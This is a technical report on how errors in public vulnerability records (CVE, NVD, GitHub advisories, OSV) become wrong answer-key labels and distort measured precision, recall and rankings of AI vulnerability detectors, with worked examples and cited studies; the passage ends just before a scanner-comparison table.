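# Label errors in vulnerability databases and what they do to tests of AI vulnerability-finding systems

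## Public vulnerability records and how they become answer keys

A vulnerability database is a public catalogue of known security flaws in software. The central one, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), dates from 1999, and the people who run other databases copy its entries and add to them. Security staff use these catalogues to find out which of their programs need an update. Researchers also use them to test systems that look for flaws. An easy test is to run the system on old software whose flaws are already public and compare its reports with the catalogue. In this report, a detector is any system that looks for flaws, whether it is a classifier trained on source code or an AI agent that reads and runs programs, and an answer key is the set of labels or expected outcomes that people score it against.

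Vulnerability records sometimes name the wrong product or list releases that never had the flaw. When test builders copy such a mistake into their answer key, it becomes a label error, an entry that does not match the facts about the software. A detector may then lose a point for a right answer or gain one for a wrong answer. How often this happens depends on which fields the test uses and how people filled them in.

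### One flaw, four records

A hypothetical image-reading library is written in C and distributed as a Python package. In 2023 a developer makes a commit (a saved change to the code) that lets the library write past the end of a block of memory. This introducing commit ships in version 1.4. In 2026 a researcher reports the flaw. The maintainers repair it in another commit, the fixing commit, and release version 2.1. Every release from 1.4 up to, but not including, 2.1 therefore contains the flaw, and no other release does.

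The researcher asks a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign identifiers within an agreed scope, for a CVE identifier. Many CNAs are software makers covering their own products; others are open-source projects, bug-bounty companies or national response teams. The CNA decides whether the report describes a security flaw, and whether it describes one flaw or several, and then writes the CVE record.

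A CVE record needs to contain little information. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, it must name an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, include a prose description and link to at least one public reference. The CNA may leave out the type at first if it cannot yet tell. The rules only recommend listing the fixed versions, and they do not require the severity, the fixing commit or the introducing commit. A record may also list a product's status as "unknown", even permanently, if someone suspects that the product has the flaw and nobody has investigated.

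Much of the outside checking comes after publication. Anyone may dispute a record, and the CNA may then reject it, merge it with another or split it in two. CNAs should correct material errors, though they may consider the effort an update takes and the age of the record. When a CNA cannot decide whether something counts as a flaw, the CVE Program tells it to assign an identifier anyway, so that people can refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue while they discuss it. Some CVE records therefore describe, by design, things that may not be vulnerabilities. Rule changes do not apply to records already published, so a test that draws on ten years of CVE records mixes entries written under several versions of the rules.

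The new record usually reaches the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) within an hour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs this database, and its staff add details to some records, a step called enrichment. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the routine. A staff member reads the linked references, searches the web for more, and tags each link by type, such as a patch. The staff member then picks a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of programming error. The imaginary library would get the code for an out-of-bounds write. If the record has no severity score, the staff member calculates one with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Finally, the staff member lists the affected products and versions in the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard naming scheme built around vendor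 and product.

A second experienced staff member checks the result before NIST publishes it. Even so, NIST acknowledges that "gaps may exist" in the lists of affected software and asks readers to report them. Many records never reach this check because NIST now schedules enrichment only for flaws that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026).

GitHub, the code-hosting company, keeps a third database, of advisories about open-source packages. It takes them from the NVD, databases for single programming languages, maintainers who publish on GitHub, and volunteers. Vulnerability advisories are either reviewed or unreviewed. For a reviewed advisory, curators check that the flaw is valid and link it to a package in a supported registry, such as PyPI for Python. An unreviewed advisory arrives automatically from the NVD feed, and nobody at GitHub checks it for validity or completeness. A researcher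 who downloads the whole database without filtering it gets both kinds. Anyone may propose an edit to an advisory, which the curators accept or reject.

The fourth record is in OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), the name of both a file format and a Google service that collects records written in it. The format exists largely because CPE names fit packages badly. A package manager identifies the library by its package name and exact version, which software has trouble matching to a vendor and product. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2023) sets out version 1.4.0 of the format, which describes a range of affected versions as a series of events. The imaginary library's record would have two events, "introduced in 1.4" and "fixed in 2.1". A program reading the record goes through the events in order, switching its answer to "vulnerable" at the first and back at the second. The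 writer can also give the range in commits, in which case the events are the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it.

Nearly everything in an OSV record is optional. The writer must supply only an identifier, the time of the last change and the version of the format. A range of affected versions needs at least one "introduced" event, but its value can be "0", which means "before every release". Suppose version 2.1 fixed a flaw that versions 1.0 to 1.3 never had. A writer who knows about the fix but never looked for the commit that introduced the flaw can simply enter "0" as introduced and "2.1" as fixed. The record then wrongly marks versions 1.0 to 1.3 as flawed.

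According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on OSV, the service processes imported records by expanding version ranges into explicit lists for some package systems, working out which commits a range covers, and linking identifiers that refer to the same flaw. It also rejects records that fall below its quality bar. Google sends anyone who spots an error to the database the record came from, since OSV does not aim to be the place where people correct facts.

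Sorted by field, the arrangement looks like this:

| Field | Who fills it in | May it be empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The CNA | Not in a CVE record |
| Product name | The CNA; NVD staff add a CPE name, GitHub curators a package name | The CVE product name, no; the CPE and package names, yes |
| Type of flaw (CWE) | The CNA or NVD staff | In a CVE record, only until the CNA knows enough |
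| Severity (CVSS) | The CNA, a package's maintainer or NVD staff | Yes |
| Affected-version range | The CNA, NVD staff, GitHub curators or a package database | A complete range, yes |
| Fixing commit | Whoever adds a link to it, or a range in commits | Yes, in all four databases |
| Introducing commit | Whoever writes a range in commits | Yes, in all four databases |

The fields in the bottom two rows are optional, but they are the ones researchers most want for an answer key.

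### What the records are for

People wrote these records to help defenders patch, and the gaps are often harmless for that purpose, so they are not negligence. Wunder, Corona and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven NVD users and surveyed 71 for *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles*. The participants regularly use the database to find patches and decide which flaws to deal with first, and most of them like it. When they run into missing or incorrect entries, they verify or complete the information elsewhere, but a script that turns 10,000 records into labels uses the entries as they are.

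GitHub's advisories serve a similar purpose by feeding Dependabot, a tool that warns developers when a package they depend on has a known flaw. Chang and Catlin (2023) explain in *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* that the OSV format is also meant to give open-source users exact information about what is vulnerable.

Mistakes in a record also affect defenders and graders differently. A company that runs version 1.3 of the imaginary library, and reads that everything before 2.1 is flawed, spends perhaps an afternoon installing an update it did not need. A company that runs version 1.4 and reads that only 2.0 is flawed stays open to attack. Someone unsure of the range therefore has good reason to make it too wide. In an answer key, the two mistakes count equally because each is one wrong label. A missing fixing commit also matters less to defenders than to graders,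 because a defender mostly needs the number of a safe release and can patch without seeing the code change.

CVE records are now arriving faster than staff can check them. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that monthly counts by Google's threat analysts rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. NIST's staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, their best year by a wide margin. The same effort would cover fewer than half of the 2026 records.

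Cornelißen writes that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. If Bressers is right, AI detectors now help produce the records that researchers will use to build answer keys for later detectors.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall measure how well a detector's reports match an answer key. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, ten of them labeled flawed in the key, and a detector reports eight functions, including six of those ten. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the functions labeled flawed that it reports, 6 out of 10, or 0.60.

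Either number alone is easy to inflate. A detector that reports all 1,000 functions has perfect recall, and one that reports only its single surest case may well have perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

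The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The detector that reports everything has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.02, whereas their ordinary average would be 0.505.

In the example, the count of eight comes from the detector alone, the ten comes from the answer key, and the six depends on both.

### Three kinds of answer key

The oldest method for training and testing classifiers starts from the fixing commit. A researcher collects CVE records that link to a code change, downloads each change, and identifies the functions the maintainers edited. The old version of each edited function is labeled "flawed" and the new version "safe". Many researchers also label the untouched functions nearby as safe, to get more examples. The detector then receives one function at a time and must predict its label. The labels depend on the link to the fixing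 commit and on the assumption that maintainers edited only the faulty code, but not on version ranges or product names. If the test also asks for the type of flaw, the answer key includes the CWE code too.

Other tests use identifiers and versions, which suits dependency scanners, tools that read the list of packages in an application and report the known flaws in each. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) built such an answer key from OSV for four package systems, covering JavaScript, Python, Java and .NET. It took a limited number of recent stable releases of each of a set of widely used packages and used OSV's query service to find which flaws affect each release. Each entry in the resulting list gives a package system, package, version and flaw. An entry for the imaginary library would read "PyPI, the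 library, 2.0, its CVE identifier", and a scanner that reports that identifier for version 2.0 is counted as correct.

This key depends on the package name, the affected-version range, and the links between identifiers, since one scanner may report a CVE number and another GitHub's own number for the same flaw. The fixing commit matters only where someone used it to work out the range. Mandl and colleagues argue that without a common reference, nobody can tell whether two scanners differ in their logic or only in the databases they use. This is a fair argument for having a reference, but it doesn't show that the reference is correct. If the OSV range for the imaginary library begins at "0", a scanner that correctly reports version 1.3 as unaffected is penalized.

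Matching is also necessary when an AI agent reviews a whole code base and writes its findings in prose. A person or program then has to decide which finding corresponds to which CVE record, and may have little to use besides the record's short description.

The remaining recipe uses running programs instead of labels. The test's builders compile the software as it stood just before the fixing commit, then compile it again with the fix applied. The detector, nowadays usually an AI agent, gets the old code and often a description of the target flaw, the one the task is about. It has to produce a proof-of-concept input, which makes the program fail in a way that shows the flaw exists. The grader runs that input on both versions. Under a before-and-after check, the detector passes if the old version crashes and the fixed version does not.

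Such a test needs the right fixing commit and, if the agent is given a description, an accurate one. It also needs software that still compiles years later and, in practice, a known proof-of-concept input, which builders use to check that their pair of programs behaves as it should. CVE records don't have to include such an input, so builders have relied on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed inputs to open-source programs and keeps the ones that cause crashes. CyberGym, a large test of AI agents, drew its tasks from OSS-Fuzz. According to Chang and Catlin, the OSV format began as a way to publish OSS-Fuzz's findings.

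## How wrong labels change a measured score

How far a faulty answer key shifts precision and recall depends, in the simplest case, on five quantities:

- *p*, the share of functions that really are flawed
- *a*, the chance that a flawed function carries the label "flawed"
- *b*, the chance that a safe function carries that label
- *t*, the chance that the detector reports a flawed function
- *f*, the chance that it reports a safe one

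A perfect key has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

### Unrelated mistakes

Take an invented test with 10,000 functions, 5% of them flawed. The people who built the key caught 60% of the flawed functions and mistakenly put the label "flawed" on 2% of the safe ones. The detector reports 80% of the flawed functions and 5% of the safe ones. Suppose also that its mistakes have nothing to do with theirs: among flawed functions it does equally well on those with right and wrong labels, and the same holds among safe functions. On average, the counts are:

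| Function | Number | Reported by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, labeled flawed | 300 | 240 |
| Flawed, labeled safe | 200 | 160 |
| Safe, labeled flawed | 190 | 9.5 |
| Safe, labeled safe | 9,310 | 465.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 875 |

Of the 875 reports, 400 are right, so the true precision is 45.7%. The true recall is 400 out of 500, or 80%. But the grader scores the reports against the labels, which mark 490 functions as flawed, and only 249.5 reports match those functions. Measured precision is therefore 28.5% and measured recall is 50.9%, and F1 falls from 0.58 to 0.37. Precision drops because the grader counts 160 correct reports as false alarms.

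In general, when the two sets of mistakes are unrelated:

$$\text{measured recall} = \frac{pat + (1-p)bf}{pa + (1-p)b} \qquad \text{measured precision} = \frac{pat + (1-p)bf}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The numerator in both fractions is the number of flawed functions that the detector and the key both label as flawed, plus the number of safe functions that they both mislabel as flawed. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) uses the same sum in a general treatment of scores measured against an imperfect reference.

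The precision formula becomes simpler if *P* stands for the true precision:

$$\text{measured precision} = aP + b(1-P)$$

So even a perfect detector would score only 60% in this example. But a detector with higher true precision also has higher measured precision, as long as *a* is larger than *b*.

Label errors can give a worse detector a higher measured recall than a better one. Measured recall is a weighted average of *t* and *f*, with weights of 61% and 39% here because only 300 of the 490 functions labeled flawed are actually flawed. A detector can therefore increase its measured recall by raising more false alarms. One that found 78% of the flaws but also reported 12% of the safe functions would have a measured recall of 52.4%, compared with 50.9% for the better detector.

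Missing labels and false labels also affect measured scores differently. If the key's only errors were missing labels (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0), measured recall would be the true 80%, but precision would fall to 27.4%, exactly 60% of its true value. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) proves this for any classifier, provided the mistakes are unrelated. If the only errors were false labels (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.02), precision would barely change, but recall would fall to 59.3%. Safe functions outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1, so even a 2% error rate puts 190 safe functions among those labeled flawed.

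Label mistakes that are unrelated to a detector's own mistakes usually make it look worse than it is, but they can also raise its measured precision. Foody gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive, a reference that is right 90% of the time and a classifier that is right 80% of the time. The reference's mistakes lower measured recall from 80% to 50% but raise measured precision slightly, from 31% to 35%. By the formula above, measured precision is higher than true precision whenever true precision is below *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*). That threshold is 50% in Foody's example and only 4.8% in the example with functions.

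### Shared mistakes

The assumption that a system's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors is often a poor one for a trained classifier, because researchers commonly train and test it on two parts of the same dataset. Suppose some functions are labeled "flawed" only because the maintainers tidied them in a commit that fixed a flaw elsewhere. The classifier can learn to report such functions, and when it reports similar ones in the test, they carry the same wrong label, so the reports are scored as correct.

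In the invented test, the number of matches can rise from 249.5 to 442 even if all five quantities stay the same and only the choice of functions the detector reports changes. The detector still finds 400 of the 500 flawed functions, but 290 of them are now among the 300 with the right label. It still raises 475 false alarms, but 152 of them now fall on the 190 safe functions labeled flawed. Its true precision and recall are therefore unchanged, although it has 192.5 more matches.

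| Overlap between the detector's mistakes and the key's | Matches | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 200 | 22.9% | 40.8% |
| Unrelated mistakes | 249.5 | 28.5% | 50.9% |
| Many mistakes in common | 442 | 50.5% | 90.2% |
| As much as possible | 490 | 56.0% | 100% |

The true values, 45.7% and 80%, lie inside both ranges, so nobody can predict the direction of the bias from error rates alone. A grader would also need to know how often the detector and the key are wrong on the same functions, which requires correct labels for at least a sample of those functions.

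Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found signs that a detector can copy the label errors in its training data. They trained LineVul, a classifier that labels C and C++ functions, on three datasets of real code and tested it on functions whose labels they had checked by hand. All of these functions were originally labeled "flawed", but between a fifth and seven-tenths of those labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. Correcting them lowered LineVul's precision by 29%, 50% and 80%. Part of that drop comes from the choice of test functions, since precision is perfect by definition when every label is "flawed". A detector that picked functions from this set at random would have lost nearly as much. However, LineVul did no better than random picking, whereas a detector whose mistakes were unrelated to the label errors would have flagged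 few of the mislabeled functions and kept most of its precision. The percentages are rough because each dataset's sample had only 70 functions.

The same study found another kind of label error, which lowered scores. Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, includes identical functions with opposite labels, and a detector that gives the same answer for the same code must get one wrong. When Croft and colleagues removed these conflicts from the test set, LineVul's precision on Juliet rose from 93.7% to 99.8%.

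Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ranked 34 models on only the ImageNet test images whose labels human reviewers had corrected. The large model NASNet came first on the original, wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The reversal is partly arithmetic, because an answer that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one. But that doesn't explain how a model arrives at the particular wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that larger models learn the labelers' systematic habits.

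A detector can also miss the same flaws as the answer key, even if it had no access to the key. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a constructed example using blood culture, which finds about half of typhoid infections and gives no false positives. Scored against blood culture, a new test that catches 80% of all infections would appear to catch 80% if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96% if they tend to miss the same ones. CVE records may create the same problem, because they cover only flaws that somebody managed to find. If those were the easier ones, a detector's recall on them overstates its recall on all flaws.

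### Recovering the true score

When the key's only fault is missing labels, correcting the score is simple in principle. In the invented test with *b* = 0, the builders labeled 300 functions flawed and missed 200 more flaws among the 9,700 labeled safe. A grader who knew that number could reason that the detector, with its recall of 80%, found 160 of the missed flaws. Adding them to the 240 matches gives 400 correct reports out of 875, the true precision. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the general version, which also covers false labels, and tested it on twelve datasets after hiding labels themselves. Their method needs the share of hidden positives. It also assumes that the known positives are a fair sample of all positives, which is doubtful for CVE records if people mostly find the easy flaws.

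A grader who knows *b*, and can assume unrelated mistakes, can also undo the effect of both kinds of error on recall:

$$\text{true recall} = \frac{\text{matches} - b \times \text{reports}}{\text{labeled flawed} - b \times \text{all functions}} = \frac{249.5 - 17.5}{490 - 200} = 80\%$$

This rearranges a correction from medical testing. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested that correction in simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. It worked well when the mistakes were unrelated and failed when they were strongly related. It could also produce impossible values when fewer than 10% of patients had the disease.

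The example with functions, at 5%, is in that range. If the grader estimated *b* at 0.03 instead of 0.02, the formula would give a recall of 117.5%, and at 0.01 it would give 61.7%. So the grader would need to know the rate of false labels to a fraction of a percentage point, which takes a very large hand-checked sample.

### Tests made of tasks

Where an AI agent passes or fails whole tasks, a wrong record can produce a defective task, for instance one whose description concerns a different flaw from the one the grader checks for. Let *q* be the share of defective tasks, *s* an agent's pass rate on the sound ones and *u* its pass rate on the defective ones. The measured pass rate is then

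$$S = (1-q)s + qu$$

An agent's *u* may depend little on its skill, because every agent fails a defective task that is impossible, and nearly every agent passes one whose grader accepts almost anything.

Suppose 15% of the tasks in another invented test are defective. Agent A passes 90% of the sound tasks and 60% of the defective ones, so it scores 85.5%. Agent B passes 88% and 75%, so it scores 86.05%. B scores higher even though A does better on the sound tasks. A's two-point lead on the sound tasks raises its overall score by 1.7 points relative to B's, but its 15-point deficit on the defective tasks lowers it by 2.25. With these pass rates, B scores higher whenever more than about 12% of the tasks are defective.

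A bigger test doesn't correct the bias that wrong labels cause. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the gap between the two agents is about 3.5 points, treating their results as independent, so B's lead of 0.55 points is too small to be meaningful. With 50,000 tasks, the standard error is about 0.2 points and the same lead looks reliable, though it is just as wrong as before. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) likewise explains that training a model on more data with wrong labels reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

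*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) documents changes in ranking on a real test that asks agents to turn questions into database queries. The team checked 100 of the test's tasks, corrected 48 and ran 16 agents on both the original and corrected versions. An agent called CHESS rose from 62% and seventh place to 81% and a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The average agent moved five places. Part of the movement comes from agents answering clearer questions, because the corrections included rewording some of them. But on 12 tasks, CHESS went from failing to passing when only the reference query had changed.

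### Confound or noise

Wrong labels confound a comparison when they are more common for one project, type of flaw or detector than for another, because the difference in scores then reflects differences in labeling as well as in skill. If the error rates differ only by chance, the errors are noise, though they may still raise or lower every score.

Statisticians also sort label errors by what the error rate depends on, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this scheme to organize the classical models. Errors can occur completely at random, at rates that depend only on the true class, or at rates that also depend on the item itself. The quantities *a* and *b* describe errors that depend only on the true class. Errors that also depend on the item are more troublesome, because a detector may react to the same features of the code that misled the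 labelers.

When label errors are more common in one project than another, a detector's measured precision can differ between them even if its true precision is the same. Suppose a detector has a true precision of 50% on each of two projects. The answer key wrongly labels 1% of the sound functions in both as flawed, but it correctly labels 90% of the flawed functions in the first project and only 50% in the second. The detector's measured precision would be 45.5% on the first and 25.5% on the second, and a reader would conclude that it struggles with the second project. Croft and colleagues found a real case of uneven labels in Big-Vul, a dataset built from CVE records. Its builders had traced most reports for Chromium, the open-source browser project, to the wrong code, and Chromium supplies 36% of the functions labeled flawed. Any comparison between Chromium and the other projects in Big-Vul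 is therefore partly a comparison of labels. Comparisons between types of flaw have the same problem when a type is common in browsers and rare elsewhere.

When two detectors are scored against the same labels, label errors often have little effect on the difference between their scores. In simulations of paired medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in that difference only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's errors and the other's did not. This could easily happen when a classifier trained on a dataset is compared with an AI agent that has never seen it. In the invented test above, two detectors with identical true scores could have measured precisions of 50.5% and 28.5% for this reason alone.

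Faults in grading software can also affect some agents more than others. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed one built for airline customer service by 13 points on tasks involving a database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered grading, and the software recorded those runs as failures. Grading them closed the gap. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault that inflated scores instead. Chen's scoring program read a customer-service database after the benchmark's code had already put the correct answer there. Fixing this cut the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%, but individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

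A change in rank after a correction doesn't prove that the old errors favored some systems over others. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair bugs in real programs. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted repairs, and the figure ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% between agents, more than chance would explain. Rescoring with the stricter tests reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of agents that had been next to each other in the ranking and not tied. But deleting the same share of accepted repairs at random also reversed about 8, because the agents in these pairs were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart and their original order was not meaningful. The correction did matter for larger differences, reducing the group of top agents that the test could not distinguish from 23 to five.

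## One flaw under several names, and wrong product and type fields

The easiest way to grade a detector's report is to compare its CVE number with the numbers in the answer key. This works only if each flaw has exactly one number of its own, but many flaws have two numbers, share one with another flaw, or have none.

### Matching by number

Two CNAs sometimes assign numbers to the same flaw because neither knows about the other's work. *Decentralized Vulnerability Disclosure via Permissioned Blockchain* (2025) explains that the remedy is to keep one number, usually the most widely cited, and mark the others "REJECTED" with a pointer to it. Until then, a detector can lose points for using the wrong number. Suppose a program has ten flaws and a detector correctly reports eight, but two of its reports use numbers that the answer key lacks. The grader counts those two as false alarms and their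 flaws as missed, so precision falls from 1 to 0.75 and recall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the key contains both numbers, the grader counts one flaw as two, and a detector that reports the flaw once gets half the credit.

One CVE number can also cover several flaws. *CVE Counting Rules*, an older CVE Program guide, told CNAs to count faults separately if they were "independently fixable", which is hard to judge from an early report. When a CNA later splits a record, the old number stays with the best-known flaw and the others get new numbers. A detector that finds two of the flaws before the split gets credit for only one. After the split, a scanner with an old copy of the record reports one number where the answer key expects several.

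Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes a rule that products must share a CVE number if they are vulnerable because they contain the same code. A grader who checks only the number will therefore credit a scanner even if it names the wrong product.

GitHub advisories and Python package advisories have their own numbers, and a correct report that uses one of these counts as wrong if the grader can't match it to the CVE number in the answer key. *Never Emitted* (2026) also found six reviewed GitHub advisories, 1.9% of its sample, with CVE numbers that the CVE Program's own service could not find. A grading script that looks up each reported number and discards the unknown ones would drop correct findings about these flaws. Another reviewed advisory was available through GitHub's query service but missing from the repository that other databases copy, so an answer key built from those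 copies would lack it.

Rejected records can cause the opposite problem by putting nonexistent flaws in the answer key. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues* gives several reasons for rejecting a record, including further research showing that the issue is not a vulnerability and someone mistyping a number in an advisory. If the test's builders copied the record before it was rejected, the test counts a miss against a detector that correctly reports nothing.

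The right label for a disputed record depends on how the dispute is resolved. According to *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* (2026), CNAs check the formal consistency of a report, and the CVE Program emphasizes issuing numbers quickly. In 2018 Mitre, acting as a CNA, assigned about 500 numbers to claimed flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Two years earlier, the program's board had discussed whether such flaws qualified but reached no conclusion. It returned to the question only after Mitre had assigned the numbers.

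### Product names and dates

Dependency scanners must match product names as well as flaws. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) gives the example of Log4j, a Java logging library. The same release appears as a file called "log4j-core-2.14.1.jar", as a package with the prefix "org.apache.logging.log4j", and in the NVD's naming scheme as the product "log4j" from the vendor "apache". A scanner misses the flaw if it fails to connect these names, and raises a false alarm if it connects a name to the wrong product. A grader's matching script that makes the same mistakes marks correct reports as wrong.

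The best-known study of such inconsistencies, *Cleaning the NVD* (2020), is now dated. Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues examined a May 2018 copy of the NVD with about 107,200 records. They checked dates, vendor and product names, severity and type of flaw, but left affected versions to earlier studies. They looked for inconsistent or incomplete entries and assumed that the underlying facts were correct, so their counts are of little use for estimating how often a record is factually wrong.

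They used rules of thumb to find pairs of names that might refer to the same vendor or product, then checked the pairs by hand. "Bea" and "bea_systems" were one company, and some of Microsoft's flaws were listed under "microsft". Of 18,991 vendor names, 1,835 were inconsistent and could be merged into 871. Of 46,685 product names, 3,101 were also inconsistent. According to the journal version by Anwar and colleagues, the corrections gave 3,514 records a new vendor name and 382 a new product name. They added more than 100 flaws to Oracle's count and 95 to Debian's, but the order of the top vendors did not change. The errors matter more for scanners, which can miss a flaw because of one misspelled name.

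*VulCPE* (2025) counted 65,088 inconsistent vendor names in 32,204 groups, using a broader method that prioritized differences in format. This is more than three times the total number of vendor names in the 2018 copy, so the two counts measure different things and cannot be used to tell whether naming got worse.

Correcting the dates changed a conclusion more clearly. The NVD's publication date is the day a record entered the database, which may be long after the flaw became public. Anwar and colleagues estimated the true disclosure date by taking the earliest date on the pages each record links to, using the 50 most common websites. About 28% of the flaws had been public for more than a week before the NVD listed them. New Year's Eve accounted for four of the ten busiest days for new flaws by the NVD's dates, but none by the estimated dates. The database has more than 1,000 records dated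 31 December 2004, but only 175 of the flaws seem to have become public that day. The estimated dates also put most disclosures early in the week, a pattern largely hidden in the NVD's dates.

This error can affect tests of AI models. Test builders often want flaws that became public after a model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have read about them. If they select by NVD date, they may include flaws that websites had described weeks earlier.

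The work on severity was more an estimate on a newer scale than a correction. Only about a third of the records had a score under version 3 of CVSS, so the team trained a neural network to predict the missing scores from the version 2 scores and other fields. It put 86% of the test records in the right severity band. Of roughly 74,000 records with only a version 2 score, 48,000 changed band, or 29,000 if the old "high" and the new "critical" count as the same. Most flaws were now rated high or critical instead of medium. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, overtook buffer overflow as the type with the most critical flaws. But the predictions also added tens of thousands of older flaws to the count, so the change in ranking does not show that the original scores were wrong.

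To correct the flaw types, the team searched the descriptions for CWE codes that staff had written there but not entered in the proper field. This corrected 2,456 records, but it filled in only 1,732 of the 26,312 records that had the type "other". After the team shared its results, NIST removed free-form vendor and product names from its data format.

### Is the type of flaw right?

Filling in a missing type code does not show that the existing codes are right. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) checked the existing codes in 15,556 CVE records published from 2017 to 2026 for open-source software, all with a public fixing commit. They built a system called CWEAgent from large language models (LLMs).

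It works in three steps. First, an LLM summarises each of the 842 CWE codes that the catalogue's maintainers allow for direct use, covering the root cause, trigger conditions and differences from similar types. Other LLM agents then read a flaw's description, advisory, fix and source code, write the same kind of summary and pick the CWE code that fits best, without seeing the NVD's choice. If the two choices differ, an LLM from a different company judges whether the NVD's is still defensible.

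| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the same code | 7,732 | 49.7% |
| The codes differ but overlap | 3,890 | 25.0% |
| The NVD's code is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.4% |
| The NVD's code conflicts with the evidence | 564 | 3.6% |
| The NVD's code is right and CWEAgent's is wrong | 2,380 | 15.3% |

In the last row the error is CWEAgent's, and in the second and third the NVD's code is at least reasonable, so the first row doesn't show that half of the NVD's types are wrong. More than 16% of the records also use broad codes, such as "improper input validation", that the catalogue discourages or prohibits. CWEAgent was not allowed to choose these codes, so it could not match those records exactly.

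Two members of the team then checked all 564 apparent errors by hand and confirmed 434, or 2.8% of the 15,556 records. This is probably an underestimate. Nobody systematically checked the records where CWEAgent agreed with the NVD, and both could have made the same mistake. In a separate test, the judging LLM caught 42 of 50 known errors. If it caught the same share here, the true number would be closer to 517, or 3.3%, before counting any shared mistakes.

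CWEAgent's accuracy is also uncertain. It chose the exact code in 85 of 100 test cases, but the team had picked cases where the NVD's label was clearly right, which were probably easier than average. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024), which did not rely on CWEAgent, found that the NVD and the software company Red Hat gave different codes to 44.3% of the flaws that both had classified. As in the 2026 audit, many of these differences may be between a general code and a specific one.

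A test that requires the exact type can therefore fail a very good detector. If CWEAgent's CWE code was the better one whenever the two codes overlapped or the NVD's was merely defensible, a detector that always gave the best code would lose about a third of its points, mostly because the NVD's code was too broad or described the flaw from another angle.

Grouping the codes into families would help with imprecise labels but not with most of the confirmed errors, since 80.5% of those put the flaw in the wrong family. A short list of corrections would also fix few of them, because the 434 errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right codes. The only common mistake was labeling an out-of-bounds read as an out-of-bounds write.

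The errors could also favor some detectors over others. According to Nong and colleagues, the wrong codes tend to fit the record's description, while the right ones become clear only from the fix or the source code. One record for the text editor Vim mentions a "heap buffer overflow" without specifying whether it was a read or a write. The NVD chose the code for a write, but the fix and the program's error output show a read. An AI agent that guesses from the description may repeat the NVD's mistake and be marked correct, while an agent that works out what the source code does is marked wrong.

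Error rates vary by type as well. The audit flagged 1.5% of the labels for cross-site scripting, a common flaw in websites, but 11.9% of those for heap-based buffer overflow, a memory error. A detector may therefore appear worse at finding memory errors partly because more of their labels are wrong. Restricting a test to severe flaws would not help, since the error rate was almost the same at every level of severity.

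### Five scanners and one answer key

Mandl and colleagues compared five package scanners using the OSV-based answer key described earlier, which had 1,000 entries, 250 for each of the four package systems. On 28 March 2026 they gave every scanner the same list of packages and versions, so that differences in finding a program's dependencies could not affect the results. Precision in this table is pooled over all four systems.

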